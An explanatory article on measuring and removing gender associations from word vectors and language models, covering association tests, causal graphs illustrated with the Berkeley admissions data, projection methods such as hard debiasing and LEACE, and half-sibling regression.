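# Causal approaches to debiasing word embeddings and language models

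## Word vectors, association tests and causal graphs

Causal debiasing methods aim to remove unwanted links to gender, race and similar attributes from the numbers that computers use to represent language. Programs that search, translate or write text represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which they learn from newspapers, books and web pages. Along with the meaning of *nurse*, they learn that nurses are usually "she". An early method, published in 2016, computes the direction that separates *he* from *she* in the space of vectors and removes it from words like *nurse*. Since 2019 researchers have also used causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what produces an association and how the association would change if someone changed one of its sources. Their work uses terms from both areas, and few readers know both sets.

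### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents one word. A program records which words occur near each other in a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. *Doctor* and *surgeon* both occur near *hospital* and *patient*, so their vectors end up close together even if the two words seldom appear in the same sentence.

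Most early studies use one of two sets of word vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied the first in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* It was trained with word2vec on Google News articles and covers 3 million words and phrases. The second is the largest public set made with GloVe, a rival method. It was trained on 840 billion words of web text and covers 2.2 million distinct words.

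Comparing the contexts in which two words appear gives different results from counting how often they appear together. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, because writers mention a nurse's gender when they find it unusual. A simple count would therefore suggest that nursing is a male occupation. The vectors still put *nurse* nearer to the female words, because the other words around it resemble those around *she* and *woman*.

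The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Differences between vectors carry meaning too. Subtracting *woman* from *man* gives roughly the same vector as subtracting *queen* from *king*, so a program can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. The difference *he* minus *she* is the simplest gender direction, a direction along which male and female words separate. Yang and Feng (2019), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, calculated the cosine between this direction and the GloVe vectors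 of three words, using vectors made from English Wikipedia. The cosine was −0.2146 for *nurse* (on the female side), 0.1830 for *colonel* (on the male side) and 0.0046 for *tree*.

*Nurse* lies about 102 degrees from the gender direction and *colonel* about 80, where 90 would be neutral. These deviations are small but, as a rough yardstick, well beyond chance, since two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in size. Gender-definition words, such as *mother* and *king*, are expected to lean because gender is part of their meaning, and a vector for *king* with no male component would be worse. The lean is a problem for words such as *nurse* and *colonel*, which no dictionary restricts to one sex.

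Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. A language model computes a vector for each word from its context, so *nurse* has different vectors in "the nurse checked the chart" and "nurse a grudge". It also uses those vectors to compute a probability for each possible next word. Researchers can therefore look for gender associations in these probabilities as well as in the vectors, for example by giving the model "The nurse said that" and comparing the probabilities of *he* and *she*.

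### Bias as association

Bolukbasi and colleagues used analogies to find and display gender stereotypes. Their program started with only the pair *she* and *he* and searched for other pairs x and y whose difference points the same way. A pair's score was cos(she − he, x − y) if x and y lay within 60 degrees of each other, and zero otherwise. The limit excludes pairs of unrelated words.

The search returned pairs such as *queen–king* and *sister–brother*, but also *nurse–surgeon*, *sewing–carpentry* and *housewife–shopkeeper*. Ten American crowd workers then judged each of 150 pairs. At least half of the workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate to gender, and at least half saw a stereotype in 29, about a fifth of the total. The occupations nearest to *she* were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest to *he* were maestro, skipper and protégé. Occupations' positions on the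 she–he line correlated at 0.51 with the crowd's ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

A more systematic measure followed within weeks. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words into paired categories. People sort faster when the pairing feels natural to them, such as flowers with pleasant words. The adaptation, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2017 as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

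WEAT compares four lists of words. The target lists, X and Y, contain the words under test, and the attribute lists, A and B, contain the words they might be associated with. Let X be male first names and Y female ones, A career words (*salary*, *office*) and B family words (*home*, *wedding*). Each name w gets a score for how much closer it lies to career than to family:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

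The effect size is the gap between the two groups of names, in units of the spread among all the names:

effect size = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Its maximum is 2. To test whether chance could produce the gap, the researcher repeatedly reshuffles the names into two new groups and counts how often the reshuffled gap exceeds the real one.

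WEAT gave an effect size of 1.81 for the association of names with career and family. Typically European American names were closer to pleasant words than typically African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50. The formula does not distinguish a harmless preference from racial prejudice. These figures also cannot be compared with the human ones (0.72 for career and family, among 38,797 people) to conclude that the machine is more prejudiced, because the human test measures variation among people and WEAT measures variation among words.

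Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed in 2019 that WEAT tends to overestimate bias, as Stańczak (2024) notes in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*. The test is designed for one vector per word, so it has to be adapted for language models. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a variant by Kurita and colleagues, which places the target and attribute words in template sentences to give the model context.

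The gender associations in word vectors can closely match real-world statistics, which makes it harder to call them errors. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by their closeness to female and male words and compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation, using 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with 1990 census data was 0.84.

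A correlation of 0.90 means that the vectors place occupations in nearly the same order and relative spacing as in the labour market. It does not show whether the vectors exaggerate the gaps between occupations, because a cosine cannot be converted into a percentage.

An accurate average can also cause harm when a program applies it to one person. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she". Google Translate at the time turned tendencies in the workforce into statements about individuals, translating "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" as "she is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations, the gender association of the word vector almost perfectly predicted the pronoun.

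Caliskan-Islam and colleagues viewed the debiasing of vectors "with skepticism", which sets them apart from most of the work that followed. They argued that gender associations are bad in a program that ranks job applicants but are what a historian needs to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. Debiasing changes what a system perceives, and they thought it better to change what the system does with its perceptions. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan proposed treating biases as part of the language and setting up an explicit way to decide which ones are acceptable. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides and on what grounds.

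### Harm to whom?

Fairness researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups, as when a résumé filter passes over women for an engineering job. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favorably than others or fails to acknowledge that it exists, even if no one loses a job or loan as a result. For example, a search for "nurse" might bring up only women.

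Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, including 54 on embeddings, and classified them by the harms that motivated them and the harms their techniques addressed. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four papers proposed a technique to measure or reduce it. Another 23 papers stated their motives vaguely or not at all. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite distant effects on hiring without measuring them.

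Blodgett and colleagues found that papers used the word "bias" for very different things. "Racial bias" could mean that African American names lay near unpleasant words, that sentiment programs scored a sentence differently when only the name in it changed, or that toxicity filters marked tweets in African American English as offensive. The first two concern people mentioned in a text, while the third concerns people who write. Blodgett and colleagues object that the papers seldom state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, although calling something a bias is already a moral judgement.

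The complaint applies to the association tests above. An effect size of 1.81 describes a set of word vectors, but whether anyone is worse off depends on what someone builds with them. A researcher can therefore reduce the effect size to zero without learning whether any system built with the vectors makes people worse off.

### Causes and paths: admissions at Berkeley

The causal vocabulary is easiest to learn on a case that has nothing to do with language. In the autumn of 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. Officials worried about a lawsuit and asked the statistician Peter Bickel to examine the records. (Many textbooks report that somebody did sue. Nobody did, according to the refsmmat report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), a blog post that traces the error.)

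Each department ran its own admissions, so Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within each department, and the gap nearly disappeared. The six largest departments, with over a third of all applicants, show how this can happen. The figures are from the University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which takes them from a statistics textbook.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
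|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments but a far lower rate overall, because just over half of the men and only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The University of Pennsylvania page removes it by keeping each department's admission rates but assuming that men and women applied to the departments in the same proportions. The overall rates are then 39% for men and 43% for women.

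So the same records yield a gap of 15 points in favour of men and a gap of 4 points in favour of women. Arithmetic cannot settle which of them bears on discrimination. That depends on what caused what, and a causal graph is a way of putting one's assumptions about causes on paper. It is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that changing the first can change the second. The usual graph for Berkeley contains two routes:

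- sex → department → admission
- sex → admission

Department is a mediator, a variable on a path from cause to outcome. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) write the graph as two equations, D = f(S) for department and A = g(S, D) for admission, where S is sex. They later object to treating sex as a separate node at all. A fuller version adds an input to each equation for all other relevant factors, such as an applicant's interests and grades.

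An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would otherwise determine it. For example, do(D = mathematics) assigns every applicant to the mathematics department. This removes the arrow from sex to department, because sex no longer affects department, and leaves the admission equation unchanged. Intervening differs from observing only the applicants who chose mathematics themselves, who may have been better prepared than the rest.

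Interventions can separate the two routes. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's illustration, one imagines sending everyone to mathematics, first with all of them reporting their sex as male, then with all of them reporting it as female. The difference between the two admission rates is a direct effect, the part of the influence of sex that bypasses the mediator. An indirect effect is the part that runs through the mediator.

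The table gives a rough estimate of both effects, assuming that nothing outside the graph affects the comparison. The men's overall admission rate is 44.5%. If men applied to the same departments but were admitted at the women's rates, their overall rate would rise to about 51.5%, so the direct effect is a gain of 7 points. If they kept the men's admission rates but applied to departments in the same proportions as women, their overall rate would fall to about 30%, so the indirect effect is a loss of 14 points. The two effects do not add up to the total gap, which is also 14 points, because they interact. Women's largest advantage was in department A, where hardly any women applied.

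The assumption in that calculation can easily fail. A confounder influences two other variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. According to the Pennsylvania page, choice of department "confounded" the effect of sex, but it is not a confounder in the causal sense because choosing a department does not change anyone's sex. Adjusting for a confounder removes an association that was never an effect of the cause, whereas adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts, removes part of a real effect.

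A true confounder at Berkeley would influence both the choice of department and the admission decision. The statistician William Kruskal suggested state of residence to Bickel as a candidate. Suppose that Californians are more likely than others to choose department A, and that its committee prefers Californians. Women seldom choose A, so those who do may include an unusually high share of Californians. A committee that penalized women could then still admit them at the same rate as men, because the preference for Californians would offset the penalty. Comparing men and women within the department would hide the discrimination. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that most of the fairness literature assumes that no such variables exist, and it considers causal models that allow for them. The table also does not measure qualifications. If the few women who applied to male-dominated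 departments were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates would suggest that those departments treated women unfairly.

The last term, counterfactual, concerns a particular person. For example, would a woman rejected by department F have been admitted if she had been a man? Given the full equations, we can answer this by inferring her other inputs, such as her interests and grades, from her record, setting sex to male, and running the equations again with those inputs. If we keep the department fixed at F, the answer concerns only the direct path. If the department can also change, she might, as a man, have applied to department A and had an advantage before any committee read the application.

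*Fair Enough?* (2023) concludes that Berkeley did not directly discriminate and that the whole disparity followed from the applicants' choices. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this vocabulary, argues in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) that legal disputes over hiring depend on the direct effect of sex or race, regardless of any earlier effect on qualifications. On that view, the admissions committees did nothing wrong, provided that confounders don't change the result.

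But other factors influence an applicant's choice of department. Bickel and his colleagues wrote that upbringing and schooling steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. A department might also have put women off through its reputation or advertising, in which case the path through the mediator would look innocent but include the department's own misconduct. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that applicants have some freedom in choosing a department but are still subject to outside influence, and concludes that deciding what is fair requires value judgements. Some later authors call a mediator a resolving variable if they have decided to accept its influence. The graph shows where this decision is needed, but not what to decide.

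The association between *nurse* and *she* also has several causes. Most nurses are women, and text about nurses reflects this. Writers add "male" when a nurse is a man but add nothing when the nurse is a woman. Some writers have only ever pictured nurses as women. The cosine of −0.2146 combines these causes, much as the admission totals combined the committees' decisions with the applicants' choices, so we can't tell from it which part of the association is a fault.

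## Removing a gender direction by projection

The oldest remedy for the lean of *nurse* towards *she* sets the cosine to zero without asking where it came from. It uses projection, which removes from a vector its component along a chosen direction. Let v be a word vector and g a gender direction of length 1. The dot product v · g measures how far v extends along g, and the projected vector is

v' = v − (v · g)g

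Since g · g = 1, the dot product of v' with g is (v · g) − (v · g) = 0. So v' is orthogonal to the gender direction, and the components of v orthogonal to g are unchanged. Subtracting the component along each of several mutually orthogonal directions removes the subspace they span.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues built their method, hard debiasing, around this formula. A single word pair is an unreliable guide to the gender direction because its words can have other meanings. For example, *man* is also a verb and a word for humanity, and one can "grandfather" a regulation. They therefore took ten pairs, including *she–he*, *woman–man* and *Mary–John*, and looked for the direction along which the two members of a pair differ most consistently. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they used it as g.

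Bolukbasi and colleagues next exempted the gender-definition words. They used dictionary definitions to find 218 of them in a vocabulary of 26,377 words, then trained a classifier on this list to extend it to 6,449 of the full 3 million words. The classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.627, and they call the choice of words partly subjective. *Rabbi* is a hard case because some Jewish congregations have female rabbis, and so is *nursing* because it can mean either the profession or breastfeeding. Most of the human judgement in the method goes into this list, because every word outside it loses its gender component.

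The third step, neutralising, applies the formula to all those other words and rescales each result to length 1.

The last step, equalising, deals with pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. These differ in more than gender, so *babysit* can stay closer to *grandmother* even after it has lost its own gender component. Equalising replaces the parts of the two vectors outside g with their average, ν, and then gives the words opposite gender components of equal size:

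ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

A neutralised word has no component along g, so its dot product with either vector equals its dot product with ν. *Babysit*, for example, is now equally close to *grandmother* and *grandfather*. However, *grandfather* loses its distinctive association with regulations. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a softer version that preserves more such distinctions, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

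Hard debiasing worked well by its developers' own measures. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 *she–he* analogies fell from 19% to 6%. When the analogy "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to ?" is completed with the original vectors, the result is *nurse*; with the new ones, it is *physician*. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

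### What the deletion leaves behind

In an invented example, three words have vectors with two entries. The first entry is gender, and the second could be anything that correlates with gender in text. The vectors are *nurse* (−0.3, 0.6), *dancer* (−0.2, 0.5) and *colonel* (0.3, −0.5). The gender direction is (1, 0), so projection sets the first entry to zero and leaves the second unchanged. *Nurse* and *dancer* are still close together and far from *colonel*, so anyone who knows that *nurse* used to lean female and *colonel* male can correctly guess that *dancer* leaned female too.

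Real vectors have hundreds of such entries, and deleting one direction hardly disturbs them. Before rescaling, the dot product of two projected vectors is

u' · v' = u · v − (u · g)(v · g)

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupation words had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction g. If two words each have a cosine of 0.08 with g, removing g changes their similarity by 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. *Nurse* moves away from *she*, but its distance from *receptionist* barely changes.

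Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender information survives debiasing. They tested the hard-debiased vectors and GN-GloVe, a method by Zhao and colleagues that trains new vectors with gender concentrated in the last entry, which users can drop. They left gender-definition words out of the main tests. They took all labels from the original vectors, so a word counted as female if it leaned towards *she* before debiasing.

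The clustering test sorted the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two groups by similarity alone. The classification test trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the gender of the other 4,000. Another test correlated each word's original gender lean with the number of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male.

| Test | Original vectors | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
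|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. The words were the most gendered in the vocabulary, so the figures for a typical word would be lower, but these are also the words that debiasing was supposed to fix. Associations between first names and career or family words also remained statistically significant in WEAT-style tests.

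Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They regard stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" and worry more about a résumé filter that isn't given an applicant's sex. Such a filter can learn from past decisions to score résumés lower for containing one female-leaning word, and then do the same for similar words. Deleting g does little to prevent this.

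### Removing every linear trace

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which searches for more gender directions when removing one is not enough. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and compares it with a threshold, so its weights form a direction. The method then projects all vectors onto the classifier's null space (the vectors for which the weighted sum is zero) and trains a new classifier on the result. It repeats this until no such classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

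Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3% and removed the two clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found. After ten rounds of removing learned directions, a linear classifier scored 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, given by pairs such as *she–he*, left it at 80.7%. People choosing pairs by hand evidently do not think of most of the ways in which text marks gender. The neighbour problem remained, however. For occupations, the correlation between a word's original lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

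*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 projections do, and changes other words' neighbours less. The projection removes the direction between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning vector.

The three invented words show why. *Nurse* and *dancer* average (−0.25, 0.55), and *colonel* is at (0.3, −0.5). Deleting the direction that joins these two points leaves one number per word: 0.013 for *nurse*, 0.055 for *dancer* and 0.034 for *colonel*. *Colonel* is now halfway between the other two, so no threshold can separate the words by gender. The words are also nearly identical now, because almost all the differences between them in this example lay along the gender direction.

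*LEACE* (2023) turned this idea into a theorem and a method, least-squares concept erasure. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can predict the attribute better than the best constant guess, under any convex measure of error.
- Every group has the same average vector.

One half of the proof is short. If the measure of error is convex, a linear classifier's average error is at least as high as it would be if each vector were replaced with its group's average. If the groups share one average, the replacements are all identical, so the classifier cannot use them to tell the groups apart.

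Many transformations would make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one that moves the vectors least, by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors. The matrix W rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the resulting component from x. For an attribute with two values, it removes a single direction, generally by an oblique projection, which can preserve more of the original vectors than an orthogonal one.

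Researchers have tested both methods on predicting a person's occupation from a short online biography, using the language model BERT to convert the text into vectors. The usual measure of bias is the gap between the shares of women and men in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly, combined over all occupations. Ravfogel and colleagues cut this gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. LEACE cut it from 0.198 to 0.084, with a smaller drop in accuracy, from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, refitting the occupation classifier to the vectors LEACE produced raised accuracy to 78.1% and brought the gap back up to 0.158.

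### The limits of a linear guarantee

LEACE hides gender from all linear classifiers across the whole set of biographies, but women's and men's vectors can still have different averages within a single occupation. Because the gap compares women and men within occupations, it could rebound even though the refitted classifier was linear. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem and trained each of their gender classifiers on a single, randomly chosen occupation, which may be why their gap stayed lower.

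In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a task and a sensitive attribute that each have two values and are associated with each other. They prove that no method can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group without also destroying the linear information that the task needs.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the women in a dataset and 2% of the men are nurses, and that a linear classifier's score is one point higher for nurses than for everyone else, among both women and men. If gender did not directly affect the score, the average would be 0.20 for women and 0.02 for men. LEACE, which is meant to make the classifier blind to gender, forces these averages to be equal. The Score must therefore be 0.18 points lower for a woman than for a man, whether both are nurses or neither is.

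He and colleagues confirmed the effect in image models. In chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE. Their variant equalises the averages within each task group but loses the overall guarantee. For biographies, the choice between the two versions depends on a judgement about whether the link between gender and occupation should itself be removed.

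The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. In the invented example, the rule "male if close to 0.034, otherwise female" still sorts all three words correctly. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the attribute in encrypted form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to block nonlinear classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses vectors and then rebuilds them, by making the compressed form independent of the attribute. This guarantees protection only if the rebuilding is perfect and the independence holds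 in the whole population.

Finally, the equal averages hold exactly only for the data used to compute them. On new text, small differences return.

### Projection inside a language model

A language model computes many vectors for each word, layer by layer, so projection can be applied in many places. In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) tried four places in BERT: the final sentence vector, the output of the last layer, every word's vector in the second-to-last layer, and that layer's attention mechanism, which controls how words influence each other. They computed gender directions from pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. In some versions they removed only part of a direction, in proportion to how much of the difference between the paired sentences it explained. In total, they produced 74 debiased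 models.

They scored each model twice. The first score measured how much more plausible BERT rated a stereotyped next sentence than an unstereotyped one, with a gender-swapped copy of each example as a control. For the second, a fairness score, they trained BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on 10,824 pairs such as "The doctor prepared a pie" and "The woman prepared a pie". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so the right answer is always "neutral". The fairness score multiplies the share of right answers by the share of occupations for which the answer is the same for women and men.

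Projection helped considerably on the second test. Unmodified BERT answered 38% of the pairs correctly and gave women and men the same answer for 9.8% of occupations. Projecting from the second-to-last layer onwards worked best, raising these figures to 80% and 81% and the fairness score from 0.04 to 0.65. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs from 88.9% to 83.7%. Projecting only the final sentence vector helped little.

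But the settings that worked best on one test were not the best on the other. Adding projection in the attention mechanism gave the lowest stereotype score, 0.19 compared with 0.31 for unmodified BERT, but the highest fairness score with that addition was 0.41. Across 76 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so a model's stereotype score did not predict its fairness score.

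### Do scores on vectors predict bias in applications?

Researchers call a score intrinsic if it describes a model's vectors or word probabilities, and extrinsic if it describes the errors or decisions of an application. Most work on debiasing word vectors assumed that lowering intrinsic scores would also lower extrinsic ones. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with hundreds of trained models. They made word vectors more or less biased, measured their bias with WEAT, and built applications on them. One application identified which person a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

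No correlation held across all conditions. The clearest was a moderate correlation for pronouns with word2vec vectors, but it disappeared with fastText, which builds word vectors from pieces of words. Many conditions showed no correlation, and some showed a negative one.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test projection. They expected it to improve WEAT scores without affecting applications, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it barely changes a word's neighbours. They instead used methods that rearrange the vectors more thoroughly, by rebalancing the training text or by pulling chosen words together and pushing others apart. The case against projection for pronouns and hate speech is therefore an inference from these two studies, and Dawkins and colleagues' results show that projection can reduce bias in at least one application.

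Later work suggests that much of the mismatch came from comparing different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application's own test sentences. Correlations for the pronoun task became moderate to high, while those for hate speech stayed near zero. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system performed worse on one kind of sentence, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure and application bias fell to r² = 0.025 when the measure was computed on a different dataset.

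The evidence for current language models is divided. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for a model and for the tasks it performs on instruction, and found that biases can carry over from one to the other. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) changed the intrinsic bias by retraining Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Decisions about credit, income and employment then became fairer in most settings. The training questions were close in subject to the decisions, which fits the finding that matched measures agree. Because the study used retraining rather than projection, it doesn't show that deleting a direction would have the same effect.

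Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, reports the opposite for social class. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, estimated the social status of people with elite or common Chilean surnames. They then scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave people with elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than people with common surnames, but scored their applications almost the same. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the status association and the surname's effect on scores was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a real correlation, but Gemini's results show that a model can have a strong association with little effect on its decisions. Each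 application listed relevant evidence, and models might rely more on the name when they have less evidence.

On balance, the 2020 warning still applies in a narrower form. An intrinsic score can be informative about bias in an application if it measures the association that the application might use, but a general score such as WEAT is a poor guide. Neither kind of score removes the need to test the application itself.

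### Bias as recoverability

These erasure methods all treat a vector as biased if gender can be recovered from it even though gender is not part of the word's meaning. They differ in which ways of recovering gender they block. Hard debiasing blocks recovery along one direction, nullspace projection and LEACE block recovery by any linear classifier, and the autoencoder aims to block recovery by any program. Their shared definition of bias is precise and easy to test. It also suits privacy, since a person who wants to keep a fact secret does not care how it leaks. But it ignores why the information is there and whether a model uses it.

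Bolukbasi and colleagues recognized that two words that lean toward the same gender may be similar for other reasons. *Mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male, but they are close because of their subject, whereas *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football* partly because both words lean female. To measure gender's contribution, they calculated how much of the similarity between two words disappears after deleting the gender direction and rescaling the vectors. For *receptionist* and *softball*, the share was 67%. This calculation counts only the component along g as gender, so it misses the traces of gender that Gonen and Goldberg found in the rest of the vector.

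The invented vectors have the same problem. The 0.6 that remains for *nurse* might come from the fact that nurses care for patients, which is part of the word's meaning, or it might equally come from women's names often appearing nearby. The number is the same either way, but erasing it would damage the vector in the first case and improve it in the second. Half-sibling regression, an early causal method, is meant to separate such sources by treating gender as a hidden common cause of many words' vectors.

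*LEACE* treats recoverability as a necessary condition for use, but it is not sufficient, because a model can ignore information that a classifier could extract. For example, linear classifiers read a word's part of speech most easily from BERT's earlier layers, but erasing that information in layer 11 of 12 does the most damage to BERT's predictions. A classifier's accuracy therefore cannot show whether or where a model relies on gender. To find out, researchers have to change the vectors while the model is running and see whether its output changes. Projection is one way to make that change.

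## Gender as a hidden common cause: half-sibling regression

The first debiasing method for word vectors to be described as causal came from astronomy. NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of 150,000 stars for four years to detect the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. The records of stars light years apart often contained the same noise. Such stars cannot affect each other, so the shared noise had to come from the telescope, as *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains. Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues used this observation to develop half-sibling regression in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes* (2015).

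### The condition the method needs

Let Y be the measured brightness of one star and Q its true brightness. N is the state of the telescope, and X is the measured brightness of many other stars. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the telescope adds an error to the true value:

Y = Q + f(N)

Nobody observes Q or N. But N also affects X, so the other stars carry information about the error. They carry no information about a planet circling this star. If we predict Y from X, the prediction can therefore pick up only the telescope's contribution, and we can subtract it:

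Q̂ = Y − E[Y | X]

E[Y | X] is the average value of Y for a given X, which is also the best prediction of Y from X. X and Y are called "half-siblings" because they share one parent in the causal graph, the telescope, and each also has a parent of its own.

If X is independent of Q and f(N) can be computed exactly from X, then E[Y | X] = E[Q] + f(N), so Q̂ = Q − E[Q], which is the true brightness up to a constant. If X determines f(N) only in part, some noise stays in the result, which is a mild failure. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the method removes part of the signal itself if X is not independent of Q.

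The condition was plausible for distant stars. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the method, combined with a model of planetary transits, led to 36 planet candidates, and that astronomers later confirmed 21 of them.

### From stars to words

Yang and Feng put gender in the telescope's place. Their graph has three arrows that matter:

- hidden gender information → gender-definition words
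- hidden gender information → all other words
- the other words' own meaning → all other words

Gender-definition words such as *mother* and *king* serve as the predictors, as the other stars do in the astronomy example. Yang and Feng assume that these words contain "little semantic content apart from the gender information". If that is true, whatever these words can predict about *nurse* must be gender information, and subtracting it leaves the meaning of *nurse* intact.

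They used a list of 223 male and 223 female words that Zhao and colleagues had compiled for GN-GloVe. Let D be a table with these 446 vectors as its columns, and let v be the vector of any other word. Ridge regression looks for 446 weights, w, that bring the weighted sum Dw close to v without becoming large. It minimises

‖v − Dw‖² + α‖w‖²

where the constant α sets the penalty on large weights. Yang and Feng chose α = 60 because it worked well in practice. The solution and the debiased vector are

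w = (DᵀD + αI)⁻¹Dᵀv and v' = v − Dw

The gender-definition words keep their original vectors.

A regression is fitted to repeated observations. For Kepler, these were brightness measurements at many moments. For word vectors, they are the 300 coordinates, as shown in the code of WEFE, a public software library that includes the method. The regression treats the seventeenth entry of *nurse* as one data point and predicts it from the seventeenth entries of *mother*, *king* and the rest. It uses no data on individual texts, writers or nurses. The coordinates are also not fixed features of language, because rotating the whole space changes them all without changing any distance or angle between words. The regression's answer rotates with the space.

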